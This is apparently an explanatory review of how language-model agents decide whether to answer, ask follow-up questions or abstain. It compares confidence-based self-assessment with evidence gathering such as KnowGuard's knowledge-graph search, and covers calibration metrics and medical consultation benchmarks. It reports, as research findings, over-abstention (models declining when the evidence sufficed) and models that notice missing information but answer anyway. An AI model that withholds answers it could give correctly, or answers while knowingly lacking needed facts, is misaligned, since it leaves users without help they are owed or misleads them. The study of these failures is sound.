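# Investigating before abstaining: should a language-model agent gather evidence or trust its own sense of uncertainty?

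## What are the two ways for a model to decide whether to answer?

A large language model, a program that learns from text to produce more text, will answer almost any question, including one that leaves out something the answer depends on. Abstention means withholding an answer or, if the model is carrying out a task, an action. Researchers have tried two ways of getting models to abstain at the right moment. With self-assessment, the model estimates how likely it is to be right and abstains when the estimate falls below a threshold. With investigation, it gathers evidence before deciding, by questioning the user, searching documents or running further checks. The choice matters most for agents, models that work on a task over several turns (exchanges with the user or with an environment such as a website), because they can often get what they lack.

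When a patient reports only abdominal pain, a self-assessing model picks the diagnosis it considers most likely and rates its confidence, say at 0.4. If the threshold for answering is 0.8, it abstains. If its designers allow questions, it asks the patient one, adds the reply to the record and rates its confidence again, repeating this until the rating exceeds the threshold. All the medical knowledge it uses comes from training, so the rating doesn't account for a rare cause it never learned about, and can still exceed the threshold.

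*KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that instead searches a knowledge graph before each decision. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts, here medical ones, as pairs of things and the relation between them. For a patient with abdominal pain, the search found a link between NRTIs, a class of HIV drugs, and acute pancreatitis, and the system reached the right diagnosis. The link only helps if the patient takes an NRTI, so finding it suggests what to ask next. It exposes a knowledge gap, which is a specific piece of information that the answer depends on and the agent lacks. Dang and colleagues call this approach investigate-before-abstain, and describe it as replacing the question "how confident am I?" with "what specific evidence am I missing?"

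The two approaches overlap. After KnowGuard's search, a language model still reads the patient's facts and the retrieved evidence and judges whether they are enough. A self-assessing model can also name a gap in what it knows about the patient. In *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated consultations, models wrote out the reasons for their doubt. One model noted that the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin and dark urine. The difference is that a self-assessing model draws its list of possible gaps from memory, while an investigating model has an outside source to check against.

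### Deferring and declining

In these two medical papers, both kinds of system "abstain" when they ask the patient another question. Li and colleagues use an abstention module whose yes-or-no output decides whether to diagnose or ask a follow-up question. KnowGuard makes the same decision at every turn, with 0 for gathering more information and 1 for diagnosing. Neither system can end the consultation by saying that no diagnosis is possible. Abstaining in this sense is deferring, which means holding back an answer for now in order to ask, search or read further.

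In most question-answering benchmarks, abstaining means ending the task without an answer and saying so. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query". This includes refusals on ethical grounds, which are a separate matter from missing evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or lack necessary details. Each model gets one response per question, and no user is there to reply.

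The same medical cases appear under both meanings. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues took the MediQ cases, deleted everything about the patient, and marked the resulting questions as ones where a model should abstain. Models almost never did. In MediQ itself, a model is meant to ask for missing patient details. AbstentionBench uses a language model to classify the responses, and that model is told to count both a request for clarification and a plain "I don't know" as abstention. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model would ask the patient for more information or simply decline to answer. The difference matters to someone with a treatable illness and one unmentioned symptom, who needs the model to ask. Near the end of their survey, Wen and colleagues argue that abstention should lead to further information gathering rather than end the conversation.

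### Three choices, three sources of evidence

An agent that can both defer and decline has three choices at each turn: answer, gather more information, or decline. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) trains a model on a version of this choice in which gathering more information means asking the user. In the paper's opening example, a user asks, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The system finds the correct legal clause and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years of continuous service. But this user has worked for fourteen months, and the system never gets that information. Under Baidya's rule, the model should answer when nothing necessary is missing, ask when the user could plausibly supply what is missing, and decline when no reply from the user would help.

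A single confidence score cannot capture that last distinction. Confidence might be low on the redundancy question because the length of service is missing, and just as low on a question about a topic that none of the system's documents cover. The user can fix only the first problem, by supplying the length of service, but a rule based only on the score has to treat both the same way.

The right choice also depends on the model. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example of a user asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has learned both answers has reason to ask which film the user means, but a model that has learned only the 2016 answer has no basis for asking. Tang and colleagues conclude that the decision to answer, clarify or abstain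 should rest on the answers a particular model has learned. That makes sense for a model working alone, but it leaves the second model giving a wrong answer to a user who meant the 1967 film. A quick search could have turned up the older film.

Evidence includes case facts and reference knowledge. Case facts are details of the particular situation that usually only the user has, such as the patient's medication or the employee's fourteen months in the job. Reference knowledge is general information in documents or databases, such as a medical guideline or the text of an employment law. The redundancy question needs both. So does the case of the patient with abdominal pain, because knowing that NRTIs are linked to pancreatitis helps little without the patient's list of medicines. A model can look something up without an exchange with the user, so a search that the user does not see counts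 as a search step, not a turn.

The remaining source is further questions that the model puts to itself. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) worked with models that answer questions about pictures. One model, asked how many colours the floor tiles had, correctly answered "two", but with such low confidence that a simple threshold would have withheld the answer. Their system instead asked what colours the tiles were, and the model confidently replied "red and white". The system keeps such replies only if the model is confident in them and they bear on the original answer, then checks whether together they support it. Self-questioning can bring out what the available material already implies, but it can't supply facts missing from that material, such as which pills a patient takes.

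### Measuring a model that may hold back

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a model that can decline to answer, because the model can raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. Researchers report coverage, the share of questions answered, together with risk, the error rate among those answered. Suppose a model diagnoses ten patients. It gives five diagnoses a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.3, and two of those are right. With a threshold of 0.8, the model answers the first five and declines the rest, so coverage is 50% and risk is one in five, or 20%.

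Lowering the risk can greatly reduce coverage. When Srinivasan and colleagues set a threshold to keep one model's risk within 10%, the model answered fewer than 4% of the questions in a visual reasoning test and withheld about 94% of its correct answers. Over-abstention means abstaining when the available evidence was enough for a correct answer.

How well a threshold works depends on the confidence scores it is applied to. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo and colleagues (2017) measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average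 the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the example, the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the confident bin and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 in the unconfident bin, so the ECE is 0.1.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cautions that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. For example, if all ten patients are in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is zero even though the model is as miscalibrated as before.

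The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. At 0.3, a right answer contributes 0.49 and a wrong one 0.09. The squared differences for the ten patients add up to 2.10, which gives a score of 0.21.

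A model can be well calibrated and still have confidence scores that don't help it decide whether to answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case of a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. In the example, that model would give a confidence of 0.6 for all ten patients. Its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so it would answer either all ten patients or none. The Brier score does reflect this, worsening from 0.21 to 0.24.

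### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold follows from what is at stake. Suppose a right answer is worth G, a wrong one costs L and declining is worth 0. If the probability of being right is p, then answering is worth, on average,

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero when p × (G + L) exceeds L, so the model should answer when

p > L / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. An answer is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average at p = 0.9, and 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 at p = 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule with G fixed at 1. The rule can also be used to find the penalty that justifies a desired threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The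 penalty is 9 points for a target of 0.9 and 3 points for a target of 0.75 (the paper prints 2, evidently a slip).

The p in this rule is the true probability, which the model doesn't have. With G = 1 and L = 4, its answers for the five patients at a stated confidence of 0.9 should have earned 2.5 points in total. Four were right and one was wrong, so they earned 0.

A sound confidence estimate helps only if the model acts on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that models' stated confidence and its calibration held steady, but the models still failed to use that confidence to abstain. Training can help. He and colleagues trained a small model to follow a target written in its instructions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy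 on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

Declining may have some value, for instance if a human expert then takes over. If that value is D, the threshold becomes (L + D) / (G + L). A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which puts the threshold at 0.7. If "I don't know" earned nothing, the threshold would be 0.5. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply the same comparison while a model is still writing out its reasoning, and stop it when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of the fallback. They also identify a drawback of stopping early, since reasoning that looks hopeless sometimes recovers.

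Waiting can also have value in a consultation, but the formula omits that value because it only compares answering with declining. An agent with p = 0.6 that could ask about medication should perhaps ask before doing either, depending on how much the reply might change p and on the drawbacks of another turn.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

If an investigating agent is more accurate than a self-assessing agent on the same patients, either of two differences could be responsible. The investigating agent has more information, and it also decides differently, because new evidence shifts its confidence and therefore the turn at which it stops asking questions.

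In the KnowGuard experiments, for example, Dang and colleagues removed parts of their system to find out what each one contributed. On a set of African medical questions, the stage that ranks retrieved evidence raised accuracy from 66.22% to 72.60%, but it also lengthened the average consultation from 2.69 turns to 7.03. The gain may have come from better evidence or from about four more replies from the patient. Accuracy also rose on the other two datasets, where consultations roughly doubled in length.

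Telling these explanations apart requires varying one component while holding the others fixed. Li and colleagues did this to study when to ask. They hid the confidence module's output from the module that writes the questions, so that only the stopping rule varied, and they added a control that stops after a set number of questions regardless of the patient's answers. Accuracy still differed between stopping rules, and the control lost accuracy when the number of questions grew too high. *ALFA* (2025) instead keeps MediQ's stopping and diagnosis modules fixed and changes only the question writer. A similarly controlled test of investigation would give two agents the same case facts and the same number of turns, but let only one consult the guidelines. A second test would give both agents the same guidelines and vary only the stopping rule.

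## How well can a model judge its own uncertainty?

Self-assessment depends on the estimate of p, the probability that the answer is right. Several methods can get this estimate from a model, and they differ considerably in quality and in how much compute they use.

### Ways to get a confidence score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D when the model answers. For a longer answer, a common score is the average probability of its tokens.

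These probabilities are often too extreme. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If two options have raw scores of 4 and 0, the usual conversion gives the first a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%. Dividing both scores by 4 first lowers it to 73%. Researchers choose the constant that minimises calibration error on questions with known answers.

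Temperature scaling does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate the two. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the ten patients in the earlier example, it is 0.71.

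The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. In MediQ, Li and colleagues tried having the model give a number between 0 and 1, pick one of five described levels such as "Somewhat Confident", or say yes or no to whether it had enough information. The described scale avoids fine distinctions, such as the one between 0.7 and 0.8, that may mean little in a model's output. With the yes-or-no version, users don't have to choose a threshold, but they also can't raise it when mistakes become more serious.

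Agreement among repeated samples is another signal. With self-consistency, as Li and colleagues used it, the model makes the same confidence judgement several times, and the system averages the ratings or takes the majority verdict. Semantic entropy looks at the answers instead. The system samples, say, ten answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten matching answers give 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.50 and a 5–3–2 split gives 1.03. Higher values mean more doubt. The weak point is a model that has learned something false and repeats it ten times, because its entropy is also 0.

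In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared several of these signals on 1,810 clinical questions with ten open models. Semantic entropy did best overall, even with a 3-billion-parameter model. Most single-pass scores did badly on both calibration and AUROC. Reliability also varied between medical specialties, so a threshold tuned on cardiology questions may not suit pediatrics.

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, apply it to medical exam questions. For each question with a known answer, they compute 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. They then find the value q that 90% of these results don't exceed. On a new question, they keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.2, so when the options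 have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, two remain, which is a reason to abstain.

The kept options are guaranteed to include the right one for at least 90% of questions overall, but accuracy may be below 90% in cases where only one option remains. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the ones used to set q. That assumption may fail when a patient leaves out a key symptom.

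If a model's weights are public, researchers can also estimate its uncertainty without relying on its output. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe's probabilities closely matched actual accuracy. The same models' stated confidence was systematically too high and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

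| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold | None |
| Stated number, described scale or yes-or-no judgement | Only the model's text | None if given with the answer, one call if given afterwards |
| Self-consistency of confidence ratings | Only the model's text | Three ratings per decision in MediQ's best version |
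| Semantic entropy | A way to group answers by meaning | Ten sampled answers in Testoni and Calixto's tests |
| Conformal threshold | Questions with known answers, plus a score | None with token probabilities, 20 sampled answers in Testoni and Calixto's version |
| Probe | Open weights and questions with known answers | Very little once trained |

### How informative is stated confidence?

Recent large models judge their own uncertainty better than their reputation for overconfidence suggests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, and the models gave a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

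The benchmark's baseline is 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. That is an easy baseline for a model that gets most questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for every answer. Its actual score was better still, so its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

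The questions made this easier, however, because a quarter of them concern facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. The models gave about 25% confidence on these, correctly treating them as guesses. A missing symptom in a medical case is much harder to notice. Results also varied widely between models. Five of the 15 did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. All 15 models predate the strongest models of late 2026.

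### Does confidence drive the choice to abstain?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence. The four-phase experiment used only answerable factual questions, each with four options.

In the first phase, the models had to pick an option on each of 1,000 questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence from token probabilities and, in a separate pass, on a ten-step verbal scale. In the second phase, they added an option to abstain and a prompt that urged caution. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. An increase of 0.1 in its first-phase confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty or the other explanations tested.

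Giving GPT-4o the option to abstain cut its right answers from 63.7% to 30.0% of the questions and its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%. It therefore lost 33.7 points of right answers to avoid 22.9 points of wrong ones. If an abstention scores zero, this raises the total score only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and 25 on which it favoured the answer less. They subtracted the average hidden state of the weaker group from that of the stronger group. Adding this difference to the hidden states during 500 other questions should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. The model abstained on 66.5%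 of questions at the strongest subtraction and 7.0% at the strongest addition. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from changes in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

That is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but that may not be confidence alone. The researchers picked the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference between the groups may partly represent the choice to abstain. Gemma's confidence was also a weak guide to accuracy. Between the two extremes, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its confidence had been a good guide, accuracy would have been much higher when it answered the fewest questions.

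In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. Abstention rose with the threshold, but the models didn't follow it exactly. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its measured confidence was 80% and the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma almost never abstained with the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

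So some models act on their confidence when a prompt offers abstention in the right words. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models don't abstain more when the penalty for errors rises. Following a stated threshold may be easier than deriving one from a penalty.

### When the question itself is the problem

Kumaran and colleagues used only questions that had an answer, but a user may ask one that doesn't. In an example from AbstentionBench, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

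Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often answer unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on the MediQ cases. Model size hardly mattered, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, and found that training to reason step by step reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science. Letting the reasoning models think for longer raised their accuracy but generally didn't improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it.

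More reasoning can improve some forms of self-assessment. GPT-5's score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one (lower is better). A model can become better at judging its answers to ordinary questions while also becoming more likely to answer defective ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards push models towards definite answers.

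*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A very hard mathematics problem counts as answerable even if the model cannot solve it, so a model that sensibly declines gets no credit.

Machcha and colleagues used MedAbstain, a benchmark built from medical exams, to test how missing information affects models' uncertainty. They had a language model remove key details from the questions, and separately added an option to abstain. Removing the details affected the models' uncertainty much less than adding the option did. Part of that difference may arise because a fifth option gives the model another place to put probability. Even so, a useful confidence score should fall clearly when a question lacks an essential fact.

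Human annotators then judged a sample of the altered questions and considered abstention appropriate in 77.55% of them. The model abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where they considered it appropriate. When the model abstained, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time. Abstaining at random would have been appropriate about 78% of the time, though Machcha and colleagues take the result to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages also fit a sample as small as 49 questions, with seven abstentions, five of them appropriate. A sample of that size would be enough to show that abstention was rare, but too small to judge how well the model chose when to abstain.

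In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from medical multiple-choice questions and added an "I abstain" option, which they presented as a safety-critical decision. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question. Lack of medical knowledge can't explain this, but the exam format may, because models have seen many tests in which one option is always right.

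Newer models have the same problem. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online lesson, describes a test in which Handler, Bedi and Shah removed the right option from 500 medical exam questions and gave the questions to five frontier models. The models chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often. Prompts that stressed safety lowered the average from roughly 70% to 48%.

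### When a first answer sticks

An agent in a consultation has to revise its confidence as replies come in. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller relative of the model in the steering experiment, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. In half the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers hid it.

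Given the same advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing its first answer therefore made the model more likely to keep it.

The models also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

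(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The models' confidence tended to drop further than this rule allows. An agent could therefore keep an early diagnosis too long when the patient's replies are neutral, and give it up too readily when one reply seems to contradict it. MediQ's doctor model may have this problem, because its initial assessment stays in the conversation for every later turn. Hiding earlier conclusions before each new confidence rating would be easy to try.

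### Failing to notice, and noticing but answering anyway

When a model answers an unanswerable question, the final answer doesn't show whether the model missed the problem or recognised it and answered anyway.

A model's ordinary confidence is a poor way to detect unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions they answered correctly, questions they answered wrongly and questions that had no answer. Confidence from token probabilities separated the correct answers from the other two groups, but it barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. It detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, while probes on the hidden states reached 0.97 to 0.99.

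The test set explains much of those probe results. Its unanswerable questions differed from the answerable ones in wording and subject, and a classifier that used only the words of the question, with no language model, reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise. The probes reached 0.69 to 0.78, while token confidence was close to chance. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best. The hidden states of these small models thus contain some information about false premises that doesn't appear in their answers. The models may not use this information, though, since a probe can pick up patterns that don't affect what a model writes.

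Telling a model to look for problems can make it challenge sound premises. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises, it challenged 57% of the sound ones. Giving the instruction only when the probe detected a likely problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognize ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. They gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that several actresses have played. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each one was ambiguous. But they almost always answered when simply given the questions. Even the model that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and the models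 asked less when they were also given Wikipedia passages.

The 60% to 80% figure overstates how much the models notice. Most were considerably worse at recognising clear questions, which suggests they tend to call questions ambiguous when asked. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, judging roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Still, a tendency to say "ambiguous" can't explain why models that flag most of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them almost never ask what the user meant.

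Reasoning models show the same split within a single response. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures this in models trained to abstain when a question leaves out necessary information. After training, Qwen3-Thinking detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%. It therefore missed the problem in 22.2% of cases and, assuming it abstained only when it had detected the problem, noticed it but answered anyway in another 14.2%. The same calculation gives 35.3% and 12.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, so both trained models missed the problem more often than they noticed it and answered anyway.

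Investigation can help a model that fails to notice missing information, because an outside source may reveal the gap. A model that notices the gap but answers anyway needs something else, such as a separate step that has it ask a question when it is unsure.

### MediQ and confidence-gated questioning

MediQ introduced an abstention module for medical consultations. The doctor model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question about the case. It writes an initial assessment, then asks a simulated patient one question at a time until the module's confidence rating passes a threshold.

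The simulated patient is a language model with access to the full medical record. When Li and colleagues let it reply freely, only 56% to 63% of its statements agreed with the record. They then split the record into single facts and had the patient reply by selecting the relevant ones, which raised agreement to 89%. This makes the test more reliable but easier than a real consultation, in which patients forget and misunderstand.

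Li and colleagues tested the doctor models without the abstention module, using a prompt that let them either ask a question or answer at each turn. In most cases the models asked nothing. Their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer from the starting information alone.

The best version used the five-level scale, had the model write out its reasons before rating its confidence, and averaged three ratings. Li and colleagues report that it beat the basic version by 22.3% and closed 51.2% of the gap between answering from the starting information and answering from the full record. The 22.3% is a relative gain, so it doesn't mean 22 percentage points. The accuracy figures for two of their models, on the larger of their two datasets, show what the gains looked like:

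| Model | Starting information only | Basic version | Best version | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 42.2% | 50.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 84.7% |

For GPT-3.5, these figures give a relative gain of 19% over the basic version and close 45% of the gap, a little less than the headline numbers. For Llama 3 70B, the best version closed only 9% of the gap. The stronger model could make much better use of a full record, but it got little of the missing information by asking questions.

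The doctor models also repeated questions and asked for things that weren't in the record. Removing the repeats and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in the basic version by 5.7 percentage points, without adding any information about the patient.

Li and colleagues also found that writing out reasons, as the best version did, made the confidence ratings more cautious and better calibrated. But in the earlier test, where the question writer couldn't see the module's output, versions with written reasons were no better at deciding when to ask. The reasons improved accuracy when the question writer could see them, because they specified the missing information and led to better questions. Much of the benefit of confidence-gated questioning therefore came from identifying specific knowledge gaps.

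## How does an agent find out what it is missing?

A confidence score of 0.4 is a reason to hold back, but it doesn't identify what to ask. In the MediQ tests, written reasons helped because they specified the missing information, but the doctor model drew them from memory. Dang and colleagues built KnowGuard to look for the missing evidence in an outside source instead.

Dang and colleagues do not rely on self-assessment because, they argue, models stick to their first answers and are unlikely to notice what their own memory lacks. They first released the paper in September 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

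### One round of KnowGuard

The outside source is a knowledge graph that the team built from more than 300 World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. It holds about 22,000 medical entities, such as drugs and diseases, and more than 100,000 relations between them. Each fact is a triplet of two entities and a relation, as in (NRTI, can cause, acute pancreatitis). The graph also stores the guideline text behind each triplet and an image of the page.

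For each patient, KnowGuard keeps a ranked list of triplets, called the evidence pool, and updates it after every reply. Suppose the patient with abdominal pain has just mentioned taking tablets for HIV. The next round goes like this:

1. The system expands the graph around the pool by collecting every triplet that shares an entity with one already there. If the pool links abdominal pain to acute pancreatitis, expansion brings in other facts about pancreatitis, including its link to NRTIs.
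2. A language model turns the patient's reply into search queries, and the system runs them against the whole graph. This direct retrieval can find facts about HIV drugs even if nothing in the pool mentions them.
3. The system gives every triplet from both searches a priority score.
4. It keeps the K triplets with the highest scores and drops the rest, so the pool never grows beyond a fixed size.
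5. The doctor model reads everything the patient has said, along with the triplets in the pool, their source text and the page images. It then either asks another question or gives a diagnosis.

Each round of expansion moves the search one link further from the complaint. A search that starts with abdominal pain can reach pancreatitis in one round and NRTIs, the HIV drugs in Dang and colleagues' case, in the next. A single search for "abdominal pain" could easily miss a drug side effect two links away.

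### Scoring the evidence

The priority of a triplet is

(w_sim × s_sim + w_rel × s_rel + w_coh × s_coh) × s_pop.

Here s_sim is the similarity between the triplet and the patient's latest reply, computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. s_rel is a language model's rating of how clinically relevant the triplet is. The coherence score, s_coh, counts how often the triplet's two entities have appeared in the pool during the conversation, which favours an established line of inquiry. The last factor, s_pop, is 1.15 if the triplet comes from a part of the graph about a group the patient seems to belong to, such as adolescents, and 1 otherwise. The published weights are 0.2 for similarity, 0.6 for relevance and 0.35 for coherence. Dang and colleagues tried three values for each and kept the middle one.

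Take two triplets with invented scores:

| Triplet | s_sim | s_rel | Coherence count | s_pop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (NRTI, can cause, acute pancreatitis) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.15 |
| (abdominal pain, is a symptom of, gastroenteritis) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 1 |

The second triplet has the higher count because abdominal pain has been in the pool since the start. If the system first divides the counts by 10, to put them on the same scale as the other scores, the NRTI triplet wins:

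- NRTI: (0.14 + 0.54 + 0.07) × 1.15 = 0.86
- Gastroenteritis: 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.62

But the published formula uses the raw count, and this reverses the order:

- NRTI: (0.14 + 0.54 + 0.70) × 1.15 = 1.59
- Gastroenteritis: 0.10 + 0.24 + 2.80 = 3.14

If similarity and relevance run from 0 to 1, together they can add at most 0.8, while a coherence count of three already adds 1.05. The problem would also get worse each round, because a triplet that stays in the pool adds at least two to its own count every time. Old facts would become harder to displace, and a new clue such as the HIV tablets might never enter the pool. Dang and colleagues may well scale the counts in practice, but the printed formula doesn't include any scaling.

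A decay rule carries part of each triplet's earlier priority into the next round:

new priority = old priority × (1 − w_decay) + this round's priority × w_decay.

With the published w_decay of 0.5, the new priority is the average of the old priority and the current score. A triplet with a priority of 0.80 that scores only 0.20 after the next reply falls to 0.50, and to 0.35 if it scores 0.20 again. Useful evidence therefore keeps some of its priority after a reply about something else, and loses more if it stays irrelevant. Raw coherence counts would also undermine this decay, because they would keep raising the current score of any triplet that remained in the pool.

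### The last step is still a judgement

These formulas rank facts by relevance, but the scores don't show whether the patient has already supplied the detail that makes a fact useful. For example, the NRTI triplet might rank first before the patient mentions any medication and still rank first after the patient has named every tablet.

The doctor model has to work that out by comparing the triplets with the patient's replies. It also has to detect conflicts in the evidence, which Dang and colleagues describe as a sign of uncertainty, because no term in the priority formula measures them.

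In the KnowGuard paper's own tests, removing all the retrieved evidence from KnowGuard left it with the same accuracy and average number of turns, to the second decimal, as the "Scale Rating" baseline on all three datasets. That baseline is MediQ's five-level confidence judgement. KnowGuard therefore appears to search for evidence first and then still rely on self-assessment to make its decision.

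The search can still prompt a question about medication that the doctor model would not have thought to ask. But the model can also read the NRTI triplet and diagnose gastroenteritis anyway. Other researchers have tried to make this less likely by having the system keep an explicit record of the information it is missing.

### Listing what is known and missing

Baidya's PassiveQA keeps one list of facts it has and another of facts it lacks. For the question "Am I eligible for the pension plan?", the known list might contain only the pension plan, while the missing list contains employment type and years of service. A simple measure of incompleteness follows:

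incompleteness = missing facts / (known facts + missing facts).

This gives 2/3 at first and 1/3 once the user has stated their employment type. But the measure treats all facts as equally important, so adding the user's name to the known list would lower it from 2/3 to 1/2 without bringing the agent any closer to an answer. The missing list is more useful than the ratio because the agent can turn each item into a question.

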